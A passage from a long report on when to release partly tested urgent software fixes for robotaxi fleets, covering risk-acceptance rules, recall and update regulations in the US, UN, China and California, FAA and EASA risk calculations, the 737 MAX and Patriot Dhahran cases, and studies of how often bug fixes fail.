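Someone who must decide overnight whether to accept the risk of a half-tested fix is more likely to get it wrong than someone with a month to think. Five conditions would make an urgent decision easier to defend: a named authority, a written rationale, independence from schedule pressure, an expiry date and a duty to finish the deferred tests. MIL-STD-882E covers the named authority and the written record, since it requires officials to document each acceptance. The other three come partly from other rules and partly from the advice of investigators and commentators.

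The standard requires only some independence in accepting risk. The users' representative has to agree to Serious and High risks, but a programme manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, can accept the rest. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of the space shuttle, went further by recommending an engineering authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

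The pressure is easy to find in the car industry. Wang Xianbin of the Gasgoo Automotive Research Institute said some suppliers to Chinese carmakers now have three or four months for both development and verification. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) quotes him as saying that when a company has cut everything else and will still miss its deadline, "the only knife left to use is on verification". He was talking about new models, but an urgent fix has a much shorter deadline. The company can also feel pressure to ship something because the public is alarmed, and to keep the cars running because it loses fares when they stop. The independent person should therefore have authority over grounding the fleet as well as over releasing the fix.

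Military practice links the expiry of a risk acceptance to events. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) treats testing, fielding and the period after fielding as separate occasions for accepting risk, so permission to test a system does not carry over into service. Airlines also use time limits. Under FAA-approved minimum equipment lists, an aircraft may fly with certain equipment broken, but the airline must repair most items within 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the category. Regulators have decided in advance that aircraft can safely do without that equipment for a while. Nobody has made such a judgement about a newly discovered fault in driving software, so acceptance of that risk should probably expire early.

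MIL-STD-882E gives the least support for a duty to finish deferred tests, because it lets a manager accept the risk instead of completing the work. Koopman and Wagner come closer to such a duty by making deployment under uncertainty depend on continued monitoring and correction. A company would do well to write the duty into the risk acceptance, with a date for each unfinished test, and to let the acceptance lapse if any test misses its date. Otherwise the tests will seem more pointless the longer the fleet runs without incident.

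### People who never agreed to the risk

In the military, a users' representative can speak for many of the people in danger. A pedestrian does not use a robotaxi, and nobody at the company represents her. Some critics therefore doubt that a company may release a partly tested fix just because it expects the fix to do more good than harm. Their argument has five premises:

1. A partly tested fix exposes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to possible new faults.
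2. These people have not agreed to the risk and can avoid it only by staying off the street.
3. The company and its passengers gain more from keeping the service running than most people outside the cars do.
4. Anyone who imposes a risk on others for gain owes each of them a justification, and a lower total does not justify the decision to a person whose own risk has gone up.
5. A fix can lower total expected harm and still raise the risk for some people.

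A net reduction in expected harm is therefore not enough by itself, because a fix can lower the total while making one group worse off. Suppose that running the old version for three more weeks would cause an expected 0.10 deaths, all among passengers. The fix would cut expected passenger deaths to 0.02 but add an expected 0.04 deaths among cyclists, so the total would fall from 0.10 to 0.06.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which a strict utilitarian would reject. Koopman and Widen do not argue from consent in these terms, but they also reject net risk as the sole test of safety, partly because a fair baseline for comparing robotaxis with human drivers is hard to establish. They also list considerations that an average leaves out, including negligence, the transfer of risk from one group to another, and equity. For example, a citywide average would not show that 11 of the 74 robotaxi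 incidents San Francisco's fire department reported occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

The US road safety regulator treats a specific dangerous behaviour as a defect and has not historically weighed it against the vehicle's overall record. Koopman and Widen cite the recall of a driving system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which allows for considerations other than the number of injuries. Koopman and Widen want definitions of safety to explicitly include legal and ethical constraints.

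Defenders of early release can answer that waiting also harms people who never agreed to the risk, such as a road worker whose sign the old software misreads. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study by Kalra and Groves (2017), makes a related case about first deployment. It modelled allowing self-driving cars in the United States once they were slightly safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were nearly perfect, and found that waiting led to many more deaths in most scenarios. The model did not cover urgent fixes, but the point still applies to them, because a company that keeps the faulty version on the road while it finishes testing is also choosing who will bear a risk.

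This reply works against using consent as a reason to leave the faulty version running. It is much weaker against restricting the fleet, because parked cars expose nobody to the old fault or to any new one the fix introduces. Grounding the fleet still carries some risk to outsiders, since some riders will travel with human drivers instead, who also hit pedestrians. But the consent argument, if accepted, favours restricting the fleet over either releasing the fix early or running the faulty version until validation is complete.

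The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. If the stop-sign fault endangers road workers, and any new fault in the repair would mainly endanger them too, a repair that lowers their overall risk meets this condition fairly easily. The repair is less fair to the cyclists in the example above. The company could make it fairer by keeping the cars off streets with cycle lanes until the tests are complete. An acceptance record should therefore state whose risk increases, as well as whether the total risk decreases.

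### American recall law

In the United States, a manufacturer may ship a fix before any federal approval. Under Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer that determines a defect is safety-related has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the October 2020 edition of the rule, requires the first report to include only the manufacturer's name, the vehicles that may have the defect, and a description of the defect and its risk.

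A manufacturer can file the report before it has a remedy. It can add its repair programme later, within five working days of confirming the details, and must amend the report within five working days if those details change. A robotaxi company could report on Monday that its cars misread stop signs and describe the repair three weeks later. It could also install the repair before filing, as long as it met the filing deadline. NHTSA can challenge an inadequate remedy, but Part 573 does not require the agency to approve one before release.

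The five-day reporting period starts when the manufacturer makes its determination, which gives a hesitant company a reason to postpone it. Part 573 discourages delay by requiring a chronology of the events behind the decision, including field reports and the dates the company received them. An investigator can then see whether managers made the determination months after engineers had the evidence.

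A manufacturer can also ask NHTSA to exempt it from a recall because the defect is inconsequential to safety. It must announce the petition in its defect report and file it within 30 days, or else supply its schedule for notifying owners. This is probably the closest American rules come to having a regulator accept an unfixed defect. For most other defects, the company decides how to handle the risk until the defect is fixed. Part 573 covers reporting and repair and does not by itself require a company to take a defective fleet off the road.

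The rule covers vehicles that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". Waymo and Cruise have both filed recalls for software in robotaxis they operated themselves, though a developer that owns and runs its own fleet might argue that its cars never left its control.

### UN Regulation 156

Many countries outside the United States, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, use *type approval*, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 156 governs software updates under this system. A manufacturer may ship a fix before approval only if the fix doesn't affect anything the authority approved.

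The manufacturer makes the initial assessment of each update. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires it to record which systems the update may affect, which of them have type approval, whether the update affects compliance, and whether the manufacturer sought approval. The manufacturer can release the update on its own authority unless the approved characteristics change, in which case it needs an extension of the approval or a new one, as Zastrow (2021) set out in slides for the carmaker Stellantis. National registration law also has to allow the update on cars already registered, and Zastrow called for countries to harmonise those laws.

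The regulation has no separate route for emergencies. The manufacturer must confirm that every update has passed verification and validation, which it could not truthfully do if it released the update before testing it. But the manufacturer writes its own procedures, within a management system that the authority has certified. It could write a shorter procedure for urgent fixes in advance and submit it to the authority, and a fix that passed would then meet the requirement. A manufacturer that improvised a shorter procedure during an emergency would be in a much weaker position.

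Regulators were still working on the rules for registered vehicles in 2026. UN R156 now has a revised version, the 01 series of amendments. A paper listed under *UN R156* in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, interprets it as requiring an identification number for each type approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. A May 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish the software in registered cars from the software in new ones. It would also clarify that they can extend an approval to update registered cars after production has ended. Without such changes, a carmaker with a sound fix for an old model could find it legally awkward to install.

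### China's update rules

China controls updates more closely. In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves vehicle models, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, issued a joint notice on over-the-air updates. The law firm CMS describes four kinds of update in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

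| What the update does | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the regulators, then release it |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a permit for the change and file before release |
| Affects autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the rules for approving models |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective product at once |

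Urgent repairs belong in the last row. In their official explanation, published in China Electronics News' *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), the regulators describe this as a way to keep the system flexible when a defect needs an urgent update. However, the company has to halt production and sales. If the repair changes the main technical parameters, the company can resume production only once it has a permit. That condition applies to new cars and does not appear to delay repairs to cars already on the road.

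The ministry seems to have repeated the point at a meeting with carmakers on 16 April 2025. According to minutes that circulated online, quoted in Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector*, companies were to treat emergency updates as recalls or production halts, and to update less often and only after sufficient verification. The minutes are weaker evidence than the notice, but Reuters reported in *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) that the ministry confirmed holding a meeting to clarify the February requirements.

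The recall process can still move quickly. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their highway driving assistance might perform poorly or give too little warning in extreme situations. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company was sending out the fix over the air that Friday. *两部门发文加强智能网联汽车产品准入和召回管理* (Wang, 2025) reports that carmakers in China carried out 19 recalls by over-the-air update in 2024, covering 4.07 million vehicles. These made up 8% of the year's recalls and 36% of the recalled vehicles.

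Xiaomi's system assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. The rules are less clear for a robotaxi, because an urgent fix to its driving software fits both of the last two rows of the table. The official explanation requires a permit for updates to automated driving at Level 3 and above, where the system takes over the driving task, and does not expressly exempt fixes for defects. A robotaxi company would be unwise to assume that calling a fix a recall excuses it from the permit.

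The notice also requires the vehicle's user to confirm an update before it goes ahead, so a repair that is ready and lawful will not run in a car whose user keeps dismissing the request. Robotaxi operators can avoid this problem by confirming updates for the whole fleet.

A further draft notice from SAMR and MIIT, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), would forbid companies to send users insufficiently tested software or to use updates to hide defects. Companies that update often would face extra inspections. The agencies published the draft in August 2025, and consultation closed in September. If it takes effect in this form, a company that ships a partly tested fix will have to show why its tests were sufficient.

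Chinese authorities have kept tightening the rules in 2026. In August they told carmakers to submit recall plans for any defects found in internal audits, as Mishra (2026) reported in *China orders carmakers to prepare recall plans*. A draft published in October would deny a new model approval while its tests were incomplete or a known safety hazard was unresolved, according to Gasgoo. The draft concerns new models, so it would not settle how much testing an urgent fix needs.

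### California's permits

Under the deployment rules California adopted in 2018, a driverless car company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it widens the operational design domain in its permit, but not before it releases an ordinary software version. It may therefore normally ship an urgent fix without waiting for DMV approval. When the company files a Part 573 report about a defect in its autonomous technology, it must send the DMV a copy.

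The state's main power is over the permit, which the DMV can suspend or revoke. It can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on this ground on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. It recalled the software in November, but the repair did not restore the permits. After a suspension, a company can install any fix, but it needs the state's agreement before the cars carry passengers again.

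Suspending a whole fleet restricts more driving than necessary when a fault appears only on certain roads. In August 2023, after several Cruise crashes, including one with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. That limit depended on the company's cooperation. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it impose partial restrictions itself, for example on fleet size, location, speed or weather. With powers like these, it could ban a fleet with a freeway fault from freeways but let the cars keep running on city streets while engineers finished testing the repair.

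## Measuring the harm while a fleet waits for a fix

Anyone deciding whether to leave a faulty fleet in service needs to estimate the harm the fault will cause before it is fixed. That harm depends on *fleet exposure*, the total amount of operation across all units in use during which the fault can cause harm. A fault that appears once in a million miles is hardly urgent in a test fleet of ten cars, but it appears every other day in a fleet that drives half a million miles a day.

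The basic estimate multiplies five numbers:

expected injuries = miles per day × triggering situations per mile × chance of failure in each × chance of injury per failure × days waited

Suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis drives 400,000 miles a day, or 100 miles per car. If the fleet encounters a road worker with a hand-held stop sign once every 100,000 miles, that makes four encounters a day. If the software misreads the sign 10% of the time, it fails 0.4 times a day on average. If one failure in 100 injures somebody, the fleet causes an average of 0.004 injuries a day, or 0.12 over a 30-day wait for the fix.

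That 0.12 is an average over many such waits. The chance of at least one injury in the 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The cars would misread about 12 signs in that time, but most companies in this position would injure no one.

The wait ends when the cars have the fix, which may be well after engineers finish it. If the company installs it steadily over ten days, the average car waits an extra five days. The trigger rate should also be the rate expected during the wait. For example, a yearly average would badly understate the danger of a snow-related fault found in January.

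### How the FAA calculates the risk

Aviation regulators use a longer version of the same product. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out how engineers estimate the risk from a fault in airliners already in service. The agency issued the original in 2011 and published a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association for makers of aircraft parts. For a fault with a constant rate, the draft's formula is:

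expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Input | Meaning in aviation | Robotaxi equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | Occurrences of the fault per flight hour | Misread signs per mile |
| U, utilisation | Hours each aircraft flies per day | Miles each car drives per day |
| Σ, number of aircraft | Aircraft with the fault | Cars with the fault |
| T, time | Days in the period | Days until the cars have the fix |
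| CP, conditional probability | Chance that an occurrence leads to a given accident | Chance that a misread sign leads to a collision |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Deaths per person exposed in such accidents | The same |
| EO, exposed occupants | Seats for passengers and crew | People in the car or in its path |

The first four inputs give the expected number of occurrences. The conditional probability converts that number into expected accidents, and the last two inputs convert expected accidents into expected deaths.

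Unlike a part failure, which happens at a particular moment, a software design error is present in every aircraft all the time, so it has no frequency of its own. The FAA has analysts instead use the frequency of another event in the sequence leading to the accident, such as the failure of a sensor that the software relies on. The robotaxi example uses the frequency of triggering situations in the same way.

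Analysts run the formula over two periods. *Total uncorrected fleet risk* covers the remaining life of the fleet, including aircraft not yet built, and assumes no mandatory fix. It helps the FAA decide whether the fault needs correcting. *Control program fleet risk* covers the time from a review board's decision that a fix is necessary until the average aircraft has it. It shows whether the planned wait is tolerable. The two figures can differ greatly. The invented stop-sign fault causes an expected 0.12 injuries in 30 days, but 7.3 over five years if the company doesn't fix it.

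Fleet risk can be low even when a few people are in serious danger. If only five aircraft have a severe fault, the expected number of deaths may be small even though nobody should board them. Analysts therefore also calculate *individual risk*, the chance that a person on board dies in an hour of flight, which is F × CP × FIR. If one group of aircraft is in more danger than the rest, they use that group's figure. A robotaxi company would need a similar calculation for people outside the car, because a worker who holds a stop sign all day on a popular robotaxi route is in far more danger than the average pedestrian.

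The draft compares the results with these guideline values.

| Measure | Guideline | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if never corrected | 3 deaths | Deciding whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Individual risk if never corrected | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same |
| Fleet risk during the correction period | 3 deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Limiting the wait |
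| Individual risk during the correction period | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Considering urgent action |
| Individual risk during the correction period | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Taking the aircraft out of passenger service |

For aircraft with fewer than 150 seats, analysts leave out the number of occupants and replace the three-death limit with a limit of 0.02. Otherwise, a fault in a small aircraft would look less urgent just because each crash would kill fewer people.

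A limit of three expected deaths usually represents a small chance of a very large accident. If a crash would kill 190 people, three expected deaths correspond to a crash probability of about 1.6%. The FAA treats the figure as a maximum and wants the fix as soon as reasonably practical even when the estimate is lower. The guidelines do not bind the review board, which can also consider other factors.

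The time available for a fix is the limit on expected harm divided by the daily risk. If the robotaxi company decided that no single fault should cause more than 0.1 expected injuries before repair, it would have 25 days to fix the stop-sign fault. A 30-day validation programme would then be too slow unless the company also reduced the exposure.

### EASA's correction times

EASA's guidance on defect correction, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), offers a quicker method based on the risk to a single aircraft. An engineer estimates how often the defect would cause a catastrophe and looks up the average time allowed for correcting it. The method is meant to confine the extra risk to a small fraction of the aircraft's life, according to AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a slide presentation published by a Spanish quality association.

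| Estimated catastrophes | Average time allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1,500 flight hours, or about six months |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 flight hours, or about three weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 flight hours, enough to return to base |

Multiplying the two columns gives the same answer in each row, a chance of about one in 6,700 that a given aircraft crashes while it waits. Engineers can therefore set a deadline in minutes. But if 1,000 aircraft each run that risk, the chance of losing at least one is about 14%, so a large fleet also needs a calculation like TARAM's.

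The guidance assumes a constant failure rate, which is wrong for metal fatigue because cracks grow. Software doesn't wear out, but its failure rate can still change when winter comes or the fleet enters a new city.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The best-known use of TARAM followed the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, in which a faulty sensor led the 737 MAX's MCAS function to push the nose down repeatedly. The permanent fix would be new software, but on 7 November the FAA first issued an emergency directive. It warned that bad sensor readings could pitch the aircraft down and required airlines to tell pilots how to recover. FlightGlobal reported that the directive did not mention MCAS.

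The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December. According to the House Transportation Committee, the analysis assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. It predicted that, even with the directive in force, leaving the software uncorrected would lead to 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life, or about 190 deaths per crash, including some people on the ground.

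The committee gives that life as 30 years, while Good Morning America put it at about 45. Both may be right, because if Boeing builds the aircraft over 15 years and each flies for 30, the fleet will be in service for 45. Either way, the FAA forecast a fatal crash every two or three years.

The FAA expected a fix for MCAS by July 2019 and never intended to leave the software unchanged for that long. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later told CNBC that the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require a fix. A review board considered the results on 11 December 2018. The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing's deliveries increased the fleet by nearly 150 between the two crashes, to 387. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to false sensor data, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

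The risk during the wait was more relevant to the decision in December than the notorious forecast of 15.4 crashes. The published figures give a rough estimate of that risk. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years each and 15.4 crash, there is one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. The fleet flew about 90 aircraft-years between the analysis and the second accident, so the FAA's assumptions implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time.

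### A bad input and a weak rule

That 1% depends almost entirely on the guess about pilots. This table, calculated from the same figures, shows that the forecast rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail.

| Crews who fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1% |
| 10% | 154 | 9% |
| 50% | 770 | 38% |

There was already reason to doubt the 1% assumption in December 2018. Two crews had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the faulty sensor. The first landed safely and the second crashed. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and both came before the directive, but they hardly suggest 99% success. A Boeing test pilot had also responded too slowly in a simulator test. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared that test with the FAA.

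The forecast of one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years after the directive also fitted the aircraft's history poorly. The fleet had flown fewer than 200 aircraft-years when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, so the forecast could be right only if that crash was extraordinary bad luck or the directive had made crews far more reliable. The draft TARAM handbook includes a check for this problem. Analysts apply their inputs to the past and compare the predicted number of accidents with the actual number.

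A good decision rule can still give the wrong answer when an input is wrong, and that is largely what happened here. Assuming 1% of crews would fail, the fleet would have reached the three-death limit in the 2011 guidelines between May and July 2019, depending on how long each aircraft flies, so one could at least argue for waiting until July for the software. With 10% of crews failing, the fleet would have reached the limit within about a month, and the FAA would have needed to act much sooner.

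But the rule used a single best estimate and gave a guess about pilots the same weight as a measured failure rate. A more careful rule would have meant calculating how many crews would have to fail before continued flight became unacceptable, and checking whether anyone could show that the real number was lower. Nobody could have shown that without testing ordinary airline crews with several alarms sounding at once.

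The draft also sets a stricter limit of one expected death, meant to prevent a second accident. On the same rough figures, the fleet would have reached that limit in about February 2019, before the Ethiopian crash, even if only 1% of crews failed.

### The FAA's explanation and later changes

The FAA's main defence was that it routinely relies on pilots. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the House Transportation Committee's staff that "Pilots are part of the system" and that the agency counts on them in many other situations. Boeing said its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's. Relying on crews is normal in aviation, and grounding an aircraft after every accident would be excessive, but that reliance is harder to justify when crews have not been told which system they have to counteract.

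Dickson, who took over the agency after both crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. But in later written answers, he acknowledged that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided MCAS needed a design change when it issued the directive.

The estimate may not have reached the people who most needed it. Only the FAA's administrator can ground an aircraft, and the committee could not establish which senior officials knew of the estimate. Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with its details.

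The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found the basic formula reasonable but criticised how the FAA used it. TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics would perform. It produced single figures with no range of uncertainty, and review boards had no guidance on how to allow for that uncertainty. The evaluation also found that the FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert left. Its 13 recommendations included a programme to measure human performance, quantitative uncertainty analysis, and a study of independent peer review.

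However, the National Academies preferred to leave the decision to ground to the administrator's judgement rather than set a numerical threshold, provided the administrator sees and understands the results. This seems sensible for an agency with time to deliberate, but a robotaxi company that must decide overnight would probably do better to agree on some thresholds in advance.

AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later Department of Transportation review also criticised the decade-old guidance and the lack of usable data on human performance. The review found that, after the second crash, the FAA had waited for more detailed data before grounding the aircraft and had not overruled its staff.

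The draft handbook answers some of these criticisms. The FAA now recommends sensitivity studies, in which analysts repeat the calculation with high and low values for uncertain inputs, and it gives human reliability as a typical example. Analysts would also record how confident they are in each value. But the agency advises them to vary only one or two inputs, and not to set every input to its high-risk value at once.

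The FAA gives this advice because exaggerated risks can draw staff away from more dangerous faults, and stacking worst cases produces scenarios that almost never happen. Proper uncertainty analysis avoids this problem by calculating how likely the combinations are. Suppose each of three independent inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of three. Using the worst value for all three multiplies the risk by 27, but a 95% range for the product reaches only about seven times the central estimate. For the stop-sign fault, the expected 0.12 injuries would become a range from about 0.02 to 0.8. The draft does not require such a range, so a review board could still underestimate the uncertainty.

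### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired at it because of a software timing error. The corrected software arrived the next day. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's audit office, traces the delay in delivering the fix almost day by day.

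The Patriot's computer lost a little precision whenever it converted its clock time for calculations, and the error grew the longer the system ran. The radar used that time to predict where an approaching missile would appear next. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough to move the search area by 687 metres.

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Army receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours |
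| 16 | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" but gives no number of hours |
| 25 | The battery, running for over 100 hours, fails to track the Scud |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Engineers corrected the software in five days. Delivering it took another ten because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. A robotaxi company can send updates over the air, but it should still count the days until the fix is installed, not just until the code is ready.

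The Army could have greatly reduced the danger in the meantime. The system lost its target once the search area had shifted by 50%. A 20% shift took eight hours, so at the same rate a 50% shift would take 20 hours. Restarting the system reset the clock and took no more than 90 seconds. In their warning, officials could have told crews to restart every few hours, but they did not use the Israeli data to calculate a limit. They assumed that nobody ran the system long enough for the shift to matter.

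Officials misjudged exposure. They knew the fault got worse with time, but they guessed how long the batteries ran when they could have asked the crews. The FAA made a similar mistake about pilots, although its guess would have been much harder to check.

Earlier delivery of the fix would have given the Patriot a chance to intercept the Scud that killed the 28 soldiers. A working Patriot could still have missed, and nobody can say with confidence how likely an interception was.

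### Why early estimates are unreliable

When engineers first find a fault, they have usually seen it only a few times. The table gives the 95% range for the number of events they should expect over the same distance in the future, assuming that events occur independently at a constant rate.

| Failures seen so far | 95% range for the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
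| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The highest plausible failure rate is about 200 times the lowest after one failure, but only about four times the lowest after ten. A company deciding on the first day therefore knows far less about the rate than it will after a week of searching its driving logs for more failures.

If the fault has never occurred in service, the FAA has analysts estimate its rate by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At that rate, the fleet would have had an even chance of seeing no events. Dividing about 3 by the hours, as in the zero-failure rule, gives a rate more than four times as high. The lower figure serves as a best estimate and the higher one as a cautious upper limit. Someone deciding whether to keep a fleet running should see both.

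Companies also miss many failures. If a robotaxi drives past a stop sign while the road worker is looking the other way, the failure may go unreported. If the company knows of 10 failures but 40 occurred, the true failure rate is four times the recorded one. The recorded failures probably include most of those that hurt someone, because injuries attract attention, and this makes the average failure look more dangerous than it is.

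Incomplete reports understate how often failures happen and can overstate how likely each one is to injure someone. These two errors can cancel out. Suppose 40 failures occur, one causes an injury, and only 10 are recorded, including that one. The recorded and actual figures both give one injury over the same number of miles. But if an analyst takes the failure rate from the incomplete reports and the chance of injury from a simulator, the estimate in this example is a quarter of what it should be.

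Better recording would help measure the harm. The US Army had portable data recorders for its Patriots, but commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. The Israelis used theirs and found the timing error. Robotaxis record far more, though engineers still have to know what to search for. Once they do, the count of known failures may jump even if the cars are driving no worse.

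The calculation goes out of date as the fleet grows. If the invented fleet expands steadily from 4,000 to 6,000 cars during the 30-day wait, expected injuries rise from 0.12 to 0.15, and by the last day the expected daily harm is one and a half times what it was at the start. Expansion into a city with more roadworks would raise the expected harm further.

Boeing's deliveries also increased the 737 MAX fleet's exposure. If the company had stopped deliveries in early December 2018, the fleet would have flown roughly 30% fewer aircraft-years by the following July, without the FAA grounding any aircraft already in service.

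## How often urgent fixes fail or cause new faults

A fix can fail completely, work only in some conditions, or cause a new fault. The estimates of harm so far leave out these failures because they are based on the danger ending once the cars have the fix. For example, with retrained software, the robotaxi that misreads a road worker's stop sign might still drive past the sign, stop for it by day but not at dusk, or stop every time but also start braking for pictures of stop signs on buses.

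A fix that does nothing can leave people worse off, because the company may lift its restrictions believing the problem is solved. A partial fix usually reduces the harm, as long as someone knows what it leaves unfixed. A new fault caused by the fix (a regression) is the hardest to plan for, because it can appear in situations unrelated to the original fault.

### Counting failures from records

Researchers seldom see a fix fail, so they look for signs of failure in bug reports and the history of code changes. For example, if a developer closes a report and someone later reopens it, the fix probably didn't fully work. But users who run into the problem again may file a new report instead, and developers sometimes reopen a report just to add a test.

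Counting reverted changes, meaning changes that developers later removed, is not a reliable way to measure how often fixes fail. The count can include changes that failed an automatic test before any user received them. It also misses faulty changes that a team left in place and patched with a second fix.

Researchers often count regressions with a method called SZZ. They start from a later repair, find the lines of code it altered or deleted, and look up the change that last touched those lines. If that change came before the bug report, they blame it for the fault. The method fails when the repair only adds lines, because there is no older line to trace. It can also wrongly identify a change that edited a traced line for a reason unrelated to the fault.

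All of these counts depend on how long the researchers wait, because a fix with no known faults after a month may still contain some. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined 20 open-source systems and found that about a third of the bugs introduced in a version were not discovered until much later.

### Incorrect fixes in operating systems

The most cited failure rate comes from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011) by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, which sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Almost half of the incorrect fixes had serious effects, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post on the study. The post also quotes an estimate by the software analyst Capers Jones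 that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

Yin and colleagues found that concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to repair. Developers got 39% of those fixes wrong. This is worrying for robotaxis, whose perception, planning and control software all run at once. Unfamiliarity also seems to matter, since developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. If a company assigns an urgent fix to whoever is on call, someone who knows the code should at least review it.

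A fix for a bad fix can also be wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied sequences in which the fix for one regression introduces another. If one fix in five were wrong, and follow-up fixes were wrong just as often, one fault in 25 would need a third attempt.

However, Yin's team studied fixes for released software in general and did not separate the urgent ones, so their figures show that fixing bugs is error-prone but don't show whether haste makes errors more likely.

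### Firefox patches released early

A study of the Firefox web browser addresses the question more directly. Its developer, Mozilla, normally tested each change for about six weeks in each of three test versions, called Nightly, Aurora and Beta, before public release. Developers could ask to move an important change forward early, which Mozilla called an *uplift*. Each skipped stage meant about six weeks less testing. *An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2018) examined the uplifts made between September 2014 and August 2016.

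The study measured failure in two ways. The first was whether an uplift needed more work, as shown by a reopened or copied bug report, a duplicate report, or another patch uplifted at least three days later. A manual check found 196 such cases among 4,958 uplifted issues, or 4%. The second was whether an uplift caused a regression, which the study determined using SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. About 8% did.

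| Version that received the early change | Uplift requests | Needed more work | Did not fix the problem at all | Caused a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4,368 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Beta | 2,614 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Release | 285 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The second figure is higher partly because a regression often gets its own bug report, while the report for the original fault stays closed. A company that judged its fixes only by reopened reports could miss half or more of their failures.

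Incomplete repair was the most common reason for reopening a report. In one case, developers fixed a crash on Windows and then found that Firefox still crashed on Linux. But some partial fixes were deliberate. Mozilla's release managers, who approve uplifts, told the researchers that for very urgent problems they often ask for a workaround first and leave the full repair to a later release. It is unfair to count these as failures, because they did what the team intended.

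Among the faulty Beta uplifts the researchers examined by hand, 37.5% caused a problem more severe than the one they were meant to solve. When a fix for a crash caused a regression, it was another crash about half the time. The researchers found no case in the public Release version where the regression was worse than the original problem. This is partly because Mozilla allowed early changes to Release only for problems that were already severe, such as security holes and widespread crashes.

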